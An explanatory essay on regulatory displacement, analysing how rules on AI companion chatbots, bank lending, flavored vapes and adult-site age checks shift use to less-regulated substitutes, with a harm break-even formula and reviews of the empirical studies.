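# How AI safety rules can push buyers toward less regulated substitutes

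## What regulatory displacement is and how to measure it

Most rules on AI apply to a category of product, such as companion chatbots, hiring tools, or models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. When a rule leads to a covered product being withdrawn, restricted or made harder to use, buyers can sometimes get much the same thing from a product outside the category, or from a seller who ignores the rule. Regulatory displacement is a shift in use, caused by a rule, from a product under scrutiny to one under less scrutiny.

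One example comes from China, where a national regulation took effect on July 15, 2026, for AI services that simulate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. It forbids providers from inducing emotional dependence and sets requirements for notice before a service closes, appeals, and intervention when a user seems at risk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what users then wrote on RedNote, a Chinese social network. Some rebuilt their companions on their own computers, which requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A model on a user's own computer has no provider, so nobody is required to provide notice,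 appeals or intervention.

Other moves are harder to classify. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character modeled on her ex-boyfriend in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. When Doubao closed the feature, she transferred her data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and also paid to recreate the character on another platform. Maoxiang is subject to the same national regulation as Doubao, so moving there is probably not displacement. Whether the move to the paid platform counts depends on how closely anyone supervises that platform.

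### Displacement and what resembles it

A category-based rule is one whose duties apply only to products that meet a written definition or threshold. The regulatory boundary is the line between what the rule covers and what it leaves out (in finance, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of a "boundary problem"). A substitute is a product that meets the same need for the buyer as the regulated one. Several other things can look like displacement from a distance, and they call for different remedies:

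- A coverage gap is use that a rule never reached, whether or not anyone moved there because of it. US state laws on age checks for adult content apply to websites where more than about a third of the material is sexual, so Reddit falls outside them, as *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) points out. The same paper supposes that people shut out of adult sites may turn to Reddit's adult communities. The gap is a fact about the statutes, while the move is a guess.
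- Noncompliance means that a rule covers a seller and the seller ignores it. The seller's existing customers need not go anywhere. If a buyer leaves a compliant seller for this one, though, that move is displacement.
- Circumvention means that a user keeps using the restricted product by getting around the restriction, for instance with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.
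- Quitting means that a user stops and takes up nothing in its place. One RedNote user described saying goodbye to the companion and relying on themselves from then on.

A single law can lead to noncompliance, circumvention, displacement and quitting. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) divided browsing hours on adult sites among these four responses.

Sellers can also take a product out of the regulated category by relabeling it, which means changing its name, stated purpose or minor features. The buyer keeps the same product and may not notice the change, but its use gets less scrutiny. Relabeling is often avoision, meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

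### How a rule decides what it covers

How a rule defines its scope determines which products buyers and sellers can use to avoid it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, collected AI rules from nineteen countries and the European Union, excluding the United States and China. They sorted definitions of general-purpose AI by which of five mechanisms each uses to bring a system into scope. Each mechanism leaves a different kind of product outside the rule. The wording alone creates these gaps, whether or not anyone exploits them.

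| Way into scope | What settles the matter | What can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | The system matches the words of a definition | A product with the same use that the words do not fit |
| Capability or compute threshold | A measured quantity passes a set number | A model just under the number |
| Context of use | How or where someone deploys the system | The same model, offered for another stated purpose |
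| Official designation | A public authority has named the system | Any system the authority has not yet named |
| Type of output | The kind of content the system produces | A system that does similar harm through other content |

A rule can combine these approaches. The EU AI Act describes a general-purpose model in words, then presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It also lets the authorities designate models as carrying that risk. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition of general-purpose AI, and fifteen of them rely on a written description, a type of output, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and a power of designation, and only South Korea adds a test of context.

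In most of these places, whether a rule applies depends on how a written definition is interpreted, which gives relabeling its best chance of working. A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about, but developers then know exactly where to stop to avoid the rule. Three quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found impose duties without defining the class of general-purpose AI at all, either in words or by a number.

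Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that lawmakers like to base rules on compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that both are often poor proxies for harm. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help decide whom to hire, and each use carries its own risks. They recommend regulating uses and impacts instead.

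A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user, though legal definitions vary. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational product offered for many tasks. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts the companion's persistent character and continuing relationship with a general assistant, whose interaction ends once it answers a question. General-purpose chatbots do not always fit this contrast. Doubao, for example, was a general chatbot with millions of user-made characters. A law based on the seller's stated purpose could miss such a product, while one based on actual use would cover it but require someone to find out how people use it.

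### When displacement outweighs the benefit

A rule can do a lot of good even if it causes some displacement. The harm from displacement depends on how much use moves and how much worse the substitute is. Of all the use the regulated product had before the rule, a share *s* stays, a share *q* stops, and a share *m*, the displacement share, moves to less scrutinized substitutes because of the rule, with *s* + *q* + *m* = 1.

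Let each unit of use do harm *h* before the rule, *c* in the product once it complies, and *u* in the substitute. Average harm was *h* and is now *sc* + *mu*, since those who quit contribute nothing. Writing the old harm as (*s* + *q* + *m*)*h* and subtracting the new harm gives the condition under which the rule reduces harm:

*s*(*h* − *c*) + *qh* > *m*(*u* − *h*)

The left side is the harm avoided among buyers who stay or quit, and the right side is the extra harm among those who move.

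Suppose that of 100 users, 70 stay, 10 quit and 20 move to a substitute, and that compliance cuts harm per user from 1 to 0.6. Total harm before the rule was 100. The 70 who stay now account for 42. If the substitute is twice as harmful as the original product was before the rule (*u* = 2), the 20 who moved account for 40 and the total falls to 82. If it is three times as harmful (*u* = 3), they account for 60 and the total is 102, slightly more than before the rule. The break-even point is *u* = 2.9.

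That break-even point changes quickly with the displacement share. If only 10 users had moved and 80 had stayed, the substitute would have to be 5.2 times as harmful as the original to cancel the benefit. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original was before the rule, displacement can reduce the rule's benefit but cannot turn it into a loss.

The formula simplifies in ways that matter for real cases:

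- The value of *c* is an average over everyone who stays, including customers of sellers who ignore the rule and users who get around it. If half of those who stay have a product with harm 0.2 and the other half carry on as before at harm 1, *c* is still 0.6.
- People who take the trouble to move may be the heaviest or most vulnerable users. If so, average values of *h* and *u* will mislead, and each group needs its own.
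- Quitting counts as pure gain. Some of the RedNote users disputed exactly this, arguing that people turn to AI companions when they have no other emotional support. If they are right, a full account has to subtract what the quitters lost.

The quantity *u* will often be the hardest to estimate, because scrutiny produces records and the substitute by definition receives less of it.

### What would count as evidence

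A fall in use of the regulated product is not enough to establish displacement, because the users who left may have quit altogether. In the example, the product loses 30 of its 100 users. Total harm would have been 42 if all 30 had quit and 102 if they had all moved to a substitute twice as harmful, but the regulated company's own figures would have been the same in both cases.

*Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) calls this trap "adjacent substitution." An online platform closes one route and sees the targeted behavior decline, but misses the same people pursuing the same aim by a neighboring route that its moderators see less well. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the bolder claim that AI rules built around risk categories predictably push harm toward unregulated fields and more opaque actors. This prediction comes from a theory of complex systems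 and is a reason to look for displacement, but someone still has to measure it.

Growth in a substitute does not by itself show displacement, because the added use may come from new users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps send requests to many different AI models. Some new models mostly attracted new users, others mostly took use from rivals, and many apps ran several models at once. Market shares can mislead even more, because a substitute can gain share without anyone leaving the product it competes with. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet their absolute use was still rising, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

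A convincing case therefore needs data on the regulated product and the substitute over the same period, ideally for the same people. It also needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without the rule. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, a study of US age-check laws, compares a state that passed a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states used to estimate what would have happened in that state without the law. It tracks searches for compliant sites, noncompliant sites and VPNs together, so it can detect a shift from one to another. However, a rule can also affect the comparison group. Researchers at Georgia Tech found signs that sites which adopt age checks may apply them even in states that do not require them. If so, the law partly affects the comparison states too, and the study will underestimate its effect.

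The timing of a rival app's growth also has to fit the rule. The Chinese government issued its AI companion regulation on April 10, 2026, three months before it took effect. Growth in March therefore cannot be a response to the published text, though growth in May might be if users expected the closures. Because the rule applies nationwide, there is also no unaffected province to compare with.

By this standard the Chinese evidence is suggestive. Yuan and colleagues analyzed 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They sampled for variety, so their material shows the kinds of things users did but gives no estimate of *s*, *q* or *m*. They also decline to attribute any particular company's decision to the regulation. Companies subject to the same regulation acted differently, and some users suspected that the closures were a way to steer them toward paid products. To the extent that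 those users were right, the rule was not the reason people left.

### What makes displacement likely

Four conditions favor displacement: demand that outlasts the rule, a close substitute, a low cost of switching, and weak enforcement.

In the Chinese case, demand persisted. Chen told Sixth Tone that she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao reopened the feature for a fee. But the attachment that sustained demand also made every substitute a worse fit. Some users who carried over chat histories and character descriptions found that the result felt like someone else, while others reported that the conversation picked up naturally.

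Switching is often harder than the number of rival products suggests. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of business teams changed their AI model provider over a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already had. On OpenRouter, where changing models is technically easy, closed models still handled about 80% of the text processed in mid-2025, even though open models reached about 90% of their performance at a much lower price. The 23% figure from July 2026 covers a narrower group of closed models, but it suggests that users will not always stay with closed models.

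Those numbers come from markets where the old product remained on sale. When a rule leads a seller to withdraw the product, users must either switch to a substitute or quit, and the difficulty of switching affects only which of these they do. One person on RedNote replied "I do not have a computer" to advice to rebuild an AI companion locally.

Enforcement affects both how many people switch to a substitute and how safe it is for them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that many small companion sites check a user's age with only a tickbox, so a minor who leaves a stricter service can easily get into one. If regulators made the small sites check age properly, fewer minors would get in, and *m* would fall. If they also made the sites safer for their users, *u* would fall too.

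## Earlier cases in lending and nicotine

Economists have studied displacement in lending and nicotine for longer than in AI, and with better data. Most US mortgage lenders report their loans to the federal government, whether or not they are banks. Many shops sell both vapes and cigarettes, and their checkout scanners record sales of each. Researchers can therefore track both the regulated product and its substitute, which is rarely possible for chatbots.

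### Goodhart's boundary problem

An effective rule, "one that actually bites," tends to penalize firms inside the boundary relative to those just outside it, wrote Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, and business then moves across. A longer version appears in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report by Goodhart and four other economists. The argument has four steps:

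1. The rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose, which usually lowers their return on capital. (Some rules raise profits instead, by increasing customers' trust or keeping competitors out. The argument does not apply to those.)
2. Returns on substitutes outside the boundary now look better, so customers and capital move there.
3. Regulated firms follow their customers by opening affiliates outside. Before 2007, commercial banks did this with conduits and structured investment vehicles, companies that held long-term assets and paid for them with short-term debt.
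4. In a crisis the flow reverses. Creditors pull money out of the unprotected firms and put it into the protected ones. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets in a hurry, which deepens the crisis.

Only the last step is specific to finance. The others can happen wherever a rule makes a profitable activity less profitable and people can do it somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

The affiliates in step 3 are a form of relabeling. Banks claimed to be passing their loans on to other investors, but they often moved them to their own investment vehicles. These were separate from the banks on paper, but the banks still bore the risk, and the losses came back to them when the market fell. Many supervisors were surprised, but according to the appendix they had no excuse, because any new rule will create a boundary problem.

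A ban on dealings between the two sides of the regulatory boundary would probably not work, according to the appendix, because foreign banks could supply the same services and hedge funds could jointly set up an institution to lend to them. If regulators use a size threshold instead, firms cluster just below it. Nor can regulators easily remove the boundary. They would have to regulate every financial firm alike, which the appendix describes as incompatible with a market economy, or regulate none, which voters would not accept.

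Regulation can still be worthwhile when it pushes buyers toward substitutes. A bank regulator mainly wants to stop important institutions from failing, and may be glad to see risky business go elsewhere. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large office development in London, and British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not. Under the harm formula, foreign lending was less dangerous to Britain than the same lending by British banks. But regulators can misjudge whether a substitute is safer. In the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the main controls did much of Britain's property lending, partly because other banks were constrained. When property prices collapsed in late 1973, the fringe banks did too, and the Bank of England organized a rescue of the better ones. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979.

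Also according to the appendix, if regulated firms make no attempt to avoid a rule, the rule may be having no effect, so a lack of displacement is not always a good sign.

### The growth of nonbank mortgage lenders

Goodhart's argument predicts the direction of the shift but not its size, and the US mortgage market offers an estimate. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) reports that nonbank lenders, which make loans without taking deposits and so escape much of bank regulation, more than doubled their share of new home mortgages between 2007 and 2017. Bank regulation became much stricter over the same years, but online lending also improved.

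Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the two causes. The new rules were national, but they weighed more heavily on some banks than on others, and different banks dominated different counties. The four economists measured the pressure on each county's banks in four ways:

- how much capital the banks had to build up;
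- how exposed they were to new capital rules on mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee);
- how exposed they were to lawsuits over their earlier mortgage lending;
- whether they had to change supervisor when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

On all four measures, banks retreated further in counties where the pressure was greater, and nonbanks grew more in those counties, filling part of the gap. This is good evidence of displacement, because a nationwide change that affected every county equally could not produce the pattern.

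Buchak and coauthors then used a model of the mortgage market to attribute roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and roughly 30% to technology. These shares are less certain than the county comparisons because they depend on the model's assumptions about how borrowers choose and lenders compete. Online lenders seem to have won customers through convenience, even though they charged about 0.15 percentage points more interest than other nonbanks, so the technology share does not count as displacement.

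Other economists explain the growth differently. Sarto and Wang (2023) point to the long fall in interest rates. When rates are high, banks have an advantage because they can fund loans with cheap deposits, while nonbanks must borrow at market rates. As rates fall, that advantage shrinks and nonbanks gain share even if the rules stay the same. In *The Secular Decline of Bank Balance Sheet Lending*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024) show that the share of private lending that stayed on lenders' own balance sheets fell from 60% to 35% between 1970 and 2023. This isn't the nonbank share, but it suggests that the rules after 2008 sped up a retreat already in progress. The earlier estimate that regulation caused 60% of the growth is careful but possibly high.

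Regulation also helped nonbanks in a way that Goodhart's four steps don't cover. The liquidity coverage ratio rule requires large US banks to hold assets that they can sell quickly in a crisis. The rule favored securities backed by federally insured mortgages, which raised their prices. Nonbanks make many of these mortgages and sell them, so their funding became cheaper, and they loosened their lending standards and lent more. In *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, Gete and Reher (2020) attribute 22% of the growth in nonbanks' market share between 2013 and 2015 to this effect.

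Growth rates can make displacement look bigger than it is. In 2011, an accounting change made banks bring more than $600 billion of assets back onto their balance sheets, and they tightened their lending to consumers. Seru's lecture cites a study by Tang, which found that applications to LendingClub, a website that matched borrowers with individual investors, rose by 25% in counties with more affected banks. The amount of money requested rose by 39%. The 25% rise amounted to 0.07 extra applications per thousand inhabitants. This is good evidence that some borrowers moved to LendingClub, but very few did.

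A family that borrows from a nonbank instead of a bank gets much the same mortgage. The added risk comes mostly from how the lender funds itself. A nonbank has no insured deposits and depends on short-term credit, much of it from banks. That risk falls on the financial system more than on the borrower, so customer complaints would be a poor guide to it.

### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

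A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt or a weak credit rating. In March 2013 the three main US bank regulators issued guidance discouraging banks from making the riskiest of these loans. The regulators were particularly concerned about deals that left a company with debt of more than six times its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

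Banks did not change much until November 2014, when the regulators clarified their expectations by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the large, closely supervised banks then cut back, and that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks. This pattern points to the guidance as the cause, because a general loss of appetite for risky loans would not explain why the cuts followed the clarification and came mainly from the most closely supervised banks.

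The leveraged loan market as a whole kept growing, with new loans reaching a record $1.03 trillion in 2017, over 40% more than in 2013, according to Seru. Four firms that Seru classes as nonbanks (Jefferies, Macquarie, KKR and Nomura) together had more than a tenth of the market. They offered borrowers a wider choice of debt than banks usually did, so some borrowers might have preferred them anyway.

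Capital rules had a similar effect on corporate lending more broadly. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer, Meisenzahl and Peydró (2021) studied syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders funds one borrower. They used a supervisory register to compare how different banks treated the same loan at the same time. Banks short of capital kept less of each loan, especially where capital requirements were high, and nonbanks took over the shares they gave up. But the nonbank share of this funding rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014, and the capital rules in question took effect in the United States only near the end of that period.

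Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged lending. If so, banks still carried part of the risk, because they were lending to the nonbanks that now lent to indebted companies. The guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but it is less clear that it made the financial system safer.

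Parliament responded in 1979 by extending the boundary, but two of the three US regulators withdrew their guidance on December 5, 2025. They were the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In a joint announcement (OCC, 2025), they blamed the guidance for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter." They also withdrew it because they considered it too broad, since it caught some loans to financially strong companies, and because they had never submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office had found that the law required this. The Federal Reserve, the third regulator, had taken no action when the law firm White & Case described the change in *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

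If the guidance was the main thing keeping this business away from banks, some of the business should return after the withdrawal. Most of it will stay with nonbanks if borrowers have come to prefer their terms. The withdrawal is only a rough test of these explanations, because regulators had already relaxed parts of the guidance after 2017.

### From flavored cartridges to nicotine analogues

In lending, the business moved to different firms. In nicotine, makers also changed the product, and did so repeatedly.

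In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced which vaping products it would act against first. Every vape on the market legally needed FDA authorization and none had it, but the agency had let many stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. It now prioritized action against flavored cartridges, the replaceable pods that Juul had made popular, except those in tobacco or menthol flavor. Disposable vapes were not part of that priority, even in fruit and candy flavors, so they faced less scrutiny although they also lacked authorization.

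In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of students, the share of high school vapers who mostly used disposables such as Puff Bar rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Much of this early move to disposables was probably a response to Juul withdrawing flavors under heavy political pressure, though people often attribute it to the FDA's policy. Juul stopped selling its fruit flavors in October 2019 and mint in November. The policy didn't take effect until February 6, 2020, partway through the 2020 survey, which ran from mid-January to mid-March.

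The same survey also shows that many students stopped vaping altogether, as the share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5% to 19.6%. Multiplying these figures by the disposable shares shows that users of disposables rose from about 0.7% of all students to 5.2%, while users of other devices fell from about 26.8% to 14.4%. On net, disposables replaced little more than a third of the decline in use of other devices. That decline had several possible causes, including an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries in 2019 and a new federal minimum age of 21.

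In July 2020 the FDA told Puff Bar's distributor to take its products off the market. Puff Bar suspended US sales, then came back in early 2021 with nicotine made in a laboratory. The change was plainly a response to the law, which defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco" and so did not cover synthetic nicotine. It was an unusually clear case of relabeling. The name, the flavors and the nicotine molecule stayed the same and only the source of the nicotine changed, so buyers had no reason to notice. In the 2021 survey, Puff Bar was the usual brand of about 26% of high school vapers, more than any other.

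Congress closed the gap in March 2022 by extending the definition of a tobacco product to include nicotine "from any source," effective April 14. Makers of synthetic nicotine products had until May 14 to apply for authorization, and from July 13 they could not lawfully sell those products without it. Congress acted quickly by its own standards, a little over a year after Puff Bar's return, but the brand had already led the youth market by then.

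The amended law left another gap because it defines nicotine by its chemical structure. By late 2023 companies were selling vapes with 6-methylnicotine, a molecule that differs from nicotine by one small added group of atoms and acts on the same receptors in the brain. They argued that the tobacco law did not apply. Synthetic nicotine had posed about the same danger as tobacco-derived nicotine because it was the same substance. Much less is known about 6-methylnicotine, and some laboratory and animal work suggests that it may be more potent. Closing the synthetic nicotine gap may therefore have pushed a few makers toward a riskier ingredient. There is much stronger evidence that sellers tried to use the new gap than that many buyers switched to their products.

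Since 2022 the bigger problem has been noncompliance. In May 2023 the FDA told border officials to detain shipments of Elf Bar, a Chinese brand of disposable vape. In the 2024 youth survey, 36% of students who vaped had recently used Elf Bar, more than any other brand. The Supreme Court sided with the FDA in April 2025 in a dispute over its refusal to authorize flavored vaping liquids, and by July the agency had authorized 39 vaping products, all tobacco or menthol flavored. In September 2025 the government announced that it had seized 4.7 million unauthorized vapes, worth an estimated $86.5 million, in Chicago. Importers had described many of the shipments vaguely and understated their value. At the start of 2026 the FDA's definition clearly covered flavored disposables, but many sellers ignored it, and a better definition would have done little to change that.

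Youth vaping still fell sharply, from 20% of middle and high school students in 2019 to 5.9% in 2024. The shift to Puff Bar and later to Elf Bar was much smaller than the overall decline, though federal enforcement probably wasn't the only cause of that decline.

### Whether flavor restrictions raised cigarette sales

States and cities went further than the FDA and restricted the sale of flavored vapes themselves, which raised the worry that vapers would take up cigarettes. This is a borderline case of displacement, because cigarettes are regulated too and were only outside the restrictions on flavored vapes. But it offers the best data of these cases on a substitute that is more dangerous than the original product.

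*E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2023) matched local flavor policies to retail sales. In a January 2024 draft, the researchers estimated that shops sold 12 more cigarettes for every 0.7-milliliter vape pod they didn't sell because of the policies. In a later version, covering more than 385 localities and seven states from January 2018 to March 2023, they estimated 11 to 15 more cigarettes per pod. Sales of flavored vapes fell sharply, while sales of unflavored ones did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The extra cigarettes were mostly non-menthol.

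Juul used to market one pod of that size as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes. By that measure, smoking replaced between 55% and 75% of the vaping that the restrictions eliminated. The restrictions would reduce harm only if vaping were at least 55% to 75% as harmful as smoking the equivalent amount. Few health researchers think it is nearly that harmful. Britain's Royal College of Physicians suggested in 2016 that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm of smoking. That figure is contested, but even if vaping were half as harmful as smoking, the restrictions would have done net harm on these numbers.

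Surveys of individuals give a similar ratio. In *Flavored e-cigarette sales restrictions and young adult tobacco use*, Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) found that daily vaping among Americans aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points in states with restrictions relative to states without them, while daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, about 60% as much. In Canada, flavor restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6%, according to Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026) in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*. Gas station and convenience store sales of tobacco-flavored and unflavored vapes rose by 123.4%, so some Canadian vapers kept vaping with products the rule allowed.

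These three studies share two authors, Friedman and Pesko, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. However, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, by a different group of economists, reached a compatible result. It found that restrictions reduced frequent and everyday vaping among young people by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but also found signs of a switch to cigarettes, most clearly at ages 18 to 20.

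Evidence from single places is weaker and mixed. *The Impact of New Jersey's 2020 E-cigarette Flavor Ban on E-cigarette, Cigarette, and Cigar Sales* reports no significant overall trend in cigarette sales, only a brief rise just after the ban. Flavored vape sales were already falling before the ban, which took effect in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic. A trend within one state also cannot show what cigarette sales would have been without the ban.

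In 2021 Friedman reported that after San Francisco banned flavored tobacco, smoking among its high school students rose relative to smoking in other school districts. Liu and colleagues replied in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2022 that the students had answered the survey in late 2018, before the city began to enforce the ban in January 2019. This objection seriously weakens the San Francisco result but does not affect the later studies, which use several years of sales data from many more places.

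Flavor restrictions probably raised cigarette sales by enough to outweigh the immediate benefit to people who stopped vaping. The main effect that could reverse this conclusion is that fewer teenagers may start vaping, which is slow to appear in sales data. A teenager who never starts because mango pods are not on the shelf may avoid decades of nicotine use, and perhaps smoking as well. The retail figures end in March 2023 and cover only ordinary shops such as gas stations, groceries and convenience stores, not online sales. If some vapers bought their flavored pods online instead, the restrictions reduced vaping by less than the figures suggest, and the number of extra cigarettes sold for each pod given up would be higher.

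## Age checks on adult websites

Some of the best evidence on displacement online comes from US laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages, because web browsing records follow the same device from site to site. These records can show whether a person who gave up one site took up another. Cigarette and vape sales figures can't show this kind of switching, since they only count how much shops sold.

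Louisiana's age-check law took effect first, on January 1, 2023, and 24 more states had followed by the end of 2025. Pornhub, the largest adult site, blocked all visitors, including adults, in almost every state with such a law. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, share a Czech owner and ignored the laws, apparently expecting that states would find it hard to sue a foreign company.

### How researchers tracked the same users

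Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, recruits panelists who install tracking software on their computers and phones. Brown and colleagues used its records of about 550,000 US adults from January 2022 to December 2024. Fifteen of the 25 states had laws early enough to study.

The software runs on the panelist's device, and Comscore takes their location from their registration details. Most traffic data instead base location on a visitor's internet address, which a VPN changes. So if a Texan reaches Pornhub through a server in Canada, Comscore still records a Texan visiting Pornhub. The records do not show VPN use directly, so the researchers inferred it from the time people kept spending on Pornhub after the block. People may have spent some of that time reading the notice announcing it, but those visits should have declined as people learned about the block, and the time spent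 on the site did not keep declining.

The researchers estimated the blocks' effects with a "stacked difference-in-differences" design. For Texas, which Pornhub blocked on March 14, 2024, they measured how browsing changed on Texan devices from 16 weeks before that date to 8 weeks after, then subtracted the change over the same weeks in states without a block. Kansas could serve as a comparison because its block came in late June, but Utah was excluded because Pornhub had blocked it in May 2023 and its users had already adjusted. The researchers built a separate comparison like this for each of the 15 states, then stacked them into one dataset and estimated an average effect. This avoids a known error in simpler designs, which can treat places already affected by a policy as unaffected.

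### Where the hours went

Before the restrictions, sites that never complied accounted for about half of the time panelists spent on the 25 most popular adult sites. Brown and colleagues worked out what happened to the other half.

| What happened | Hours per 100 before the restrictions | Share of the 50 restricted hours | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 | not restricted | Noncompliance |
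| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 | 60% | Circumvention |
| Moved from restricted sites to noncompliant ones | 10 | 20% | Displacement |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% | Quitting |

Only the 10 hours that moved count as displacement, which is 20% of the 50 restricted hours. This share excludes the other 50 hours because they were on sites where nothing had changed. Including them would give 10%. Noncompliance preserved 50 hours and circumvention preserved 30, compared with 10 for displacement.

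Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on all adult sites together fell by only 8%. Anyone looking only at Pornhub's own figures would have greatly overestimated the overall drop.

These numbers also give a break-even point for harm. If an hour on Pornhub does as much harm through a VPN as it did before, the 30 hours of circumvention don't change the total. The 10 hours that stopped then outweigh the extra harm from the 10 that moved, as long as an hour on a noncompliant site is less than twice as harmful as an hour on a restricted one. Nobody has measured that ratio. Pornhub removed all its unverified videos after a 2020 newspaper article about child sexual abuse material on the site, which suggests that some of its rivals are worse, but not that they are twice as bad. The calculation also concerns adults, whom the laws were not meant to protect.

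Critics had warned that the laws would push people toward obscure and more dangerous sites. Using Comscore data on visits to more than 200,000 adult sites, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already the second and third most visited sites of their type. Reddit and other social media did not absorb most of the lost time either. Use of Reddit and TikTok seems to have risen and use of X did not, but these estimates are imprecise, and the combined change across the three was less than half the drop in time on adult sites.

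The panel includes no minors, which is its largest limitation, and the indirect evidence about them conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of their use continued through VPNs, and teenagers might behave similarly. But use on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which may mean that some children who visited the sites on a family computer stopped.

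The panel also misses private browsing, which doesn't get around a block but may account for much of people's viewing. Desktops and laptops made up 87% of the devices, while Pornhub says about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. These gaps make the exact national split uncertain. They cast less doubt on the finding that the restrictions changed behavior, because the same gaps affected the comparison states.

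The split may also have changed since 2024. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and Florida has sued XVideos and XNXX. If those two sites start to comply, the noncompliant half will shrink, and anyone who wants to avoid an age check will have to look further.

### Why search data give a different picture

An earlier study concluded instead that people adapt mainly by moving to sites without age checks. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% compared with the synthetic control. Searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, for VPNs by 23.6%, and for the word "porn" by 4.3%. The researchers registered their main analysis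 in advance and found similar results when they reran it in thousands of variations.

Searches changed in the same directions as browsing time, but they are a poor measure of how much use shifted. Google scores each term from 0 to 100 relative to that term's own busiest week, so a point represents a different number of searches for Pornhub than for XVideos. In Comscore's data, Pornhub lost 0.76 minutes per device per week and XVideos gained 0.32, less than half as much. The search scores for the first month would suggest that nearly everyone switched, because Pornhub lost about 140 points and XVideos gained 137.

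Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. People new to XVideos are more likely to search for it than regular visitors, who can type the address. That may be why searches for XVideos rose by 48% while time on the site rose by about a third. Searches can understate VPN use, because one search can lead to months of use and people who already have a VPN don't need to search for one. Once they turn it on, Google may also count their searches in another state. The search data therefore make VPNs look like a smaller response than switching sites, although VPNs preserved three times as many hours.

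Surveys can mislead in the same direction. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by All About Cookies, a consumer website, in which more than half of the people who had faced an online age check said they had found a way around it. They most often named switching to a less regulated site (45%), while 22% named VPNs. Because the survey counted people while Comscore measures minutes, both results could be right if the heaviest users prefer VPNs. The survey also asked about age checks in general, not only those on adult sites.

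### Britain after July 2025

The UK's Online Safety Act has required age checks on pornography since July 25, 2025, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Daily UK visits to Pornhub fell 47%, from 3.6 million on July 24 to 1.9 million on August 8, according to The Guardian's *UK traffic to popular porn sites slumps after age checks introduced* (2025). Visits to XVideos also fell 47%, and visits to xHamster fell 39%. As in China, there is no unaffected region to compare, but such a sudden fall is hard to explain without the age checks.

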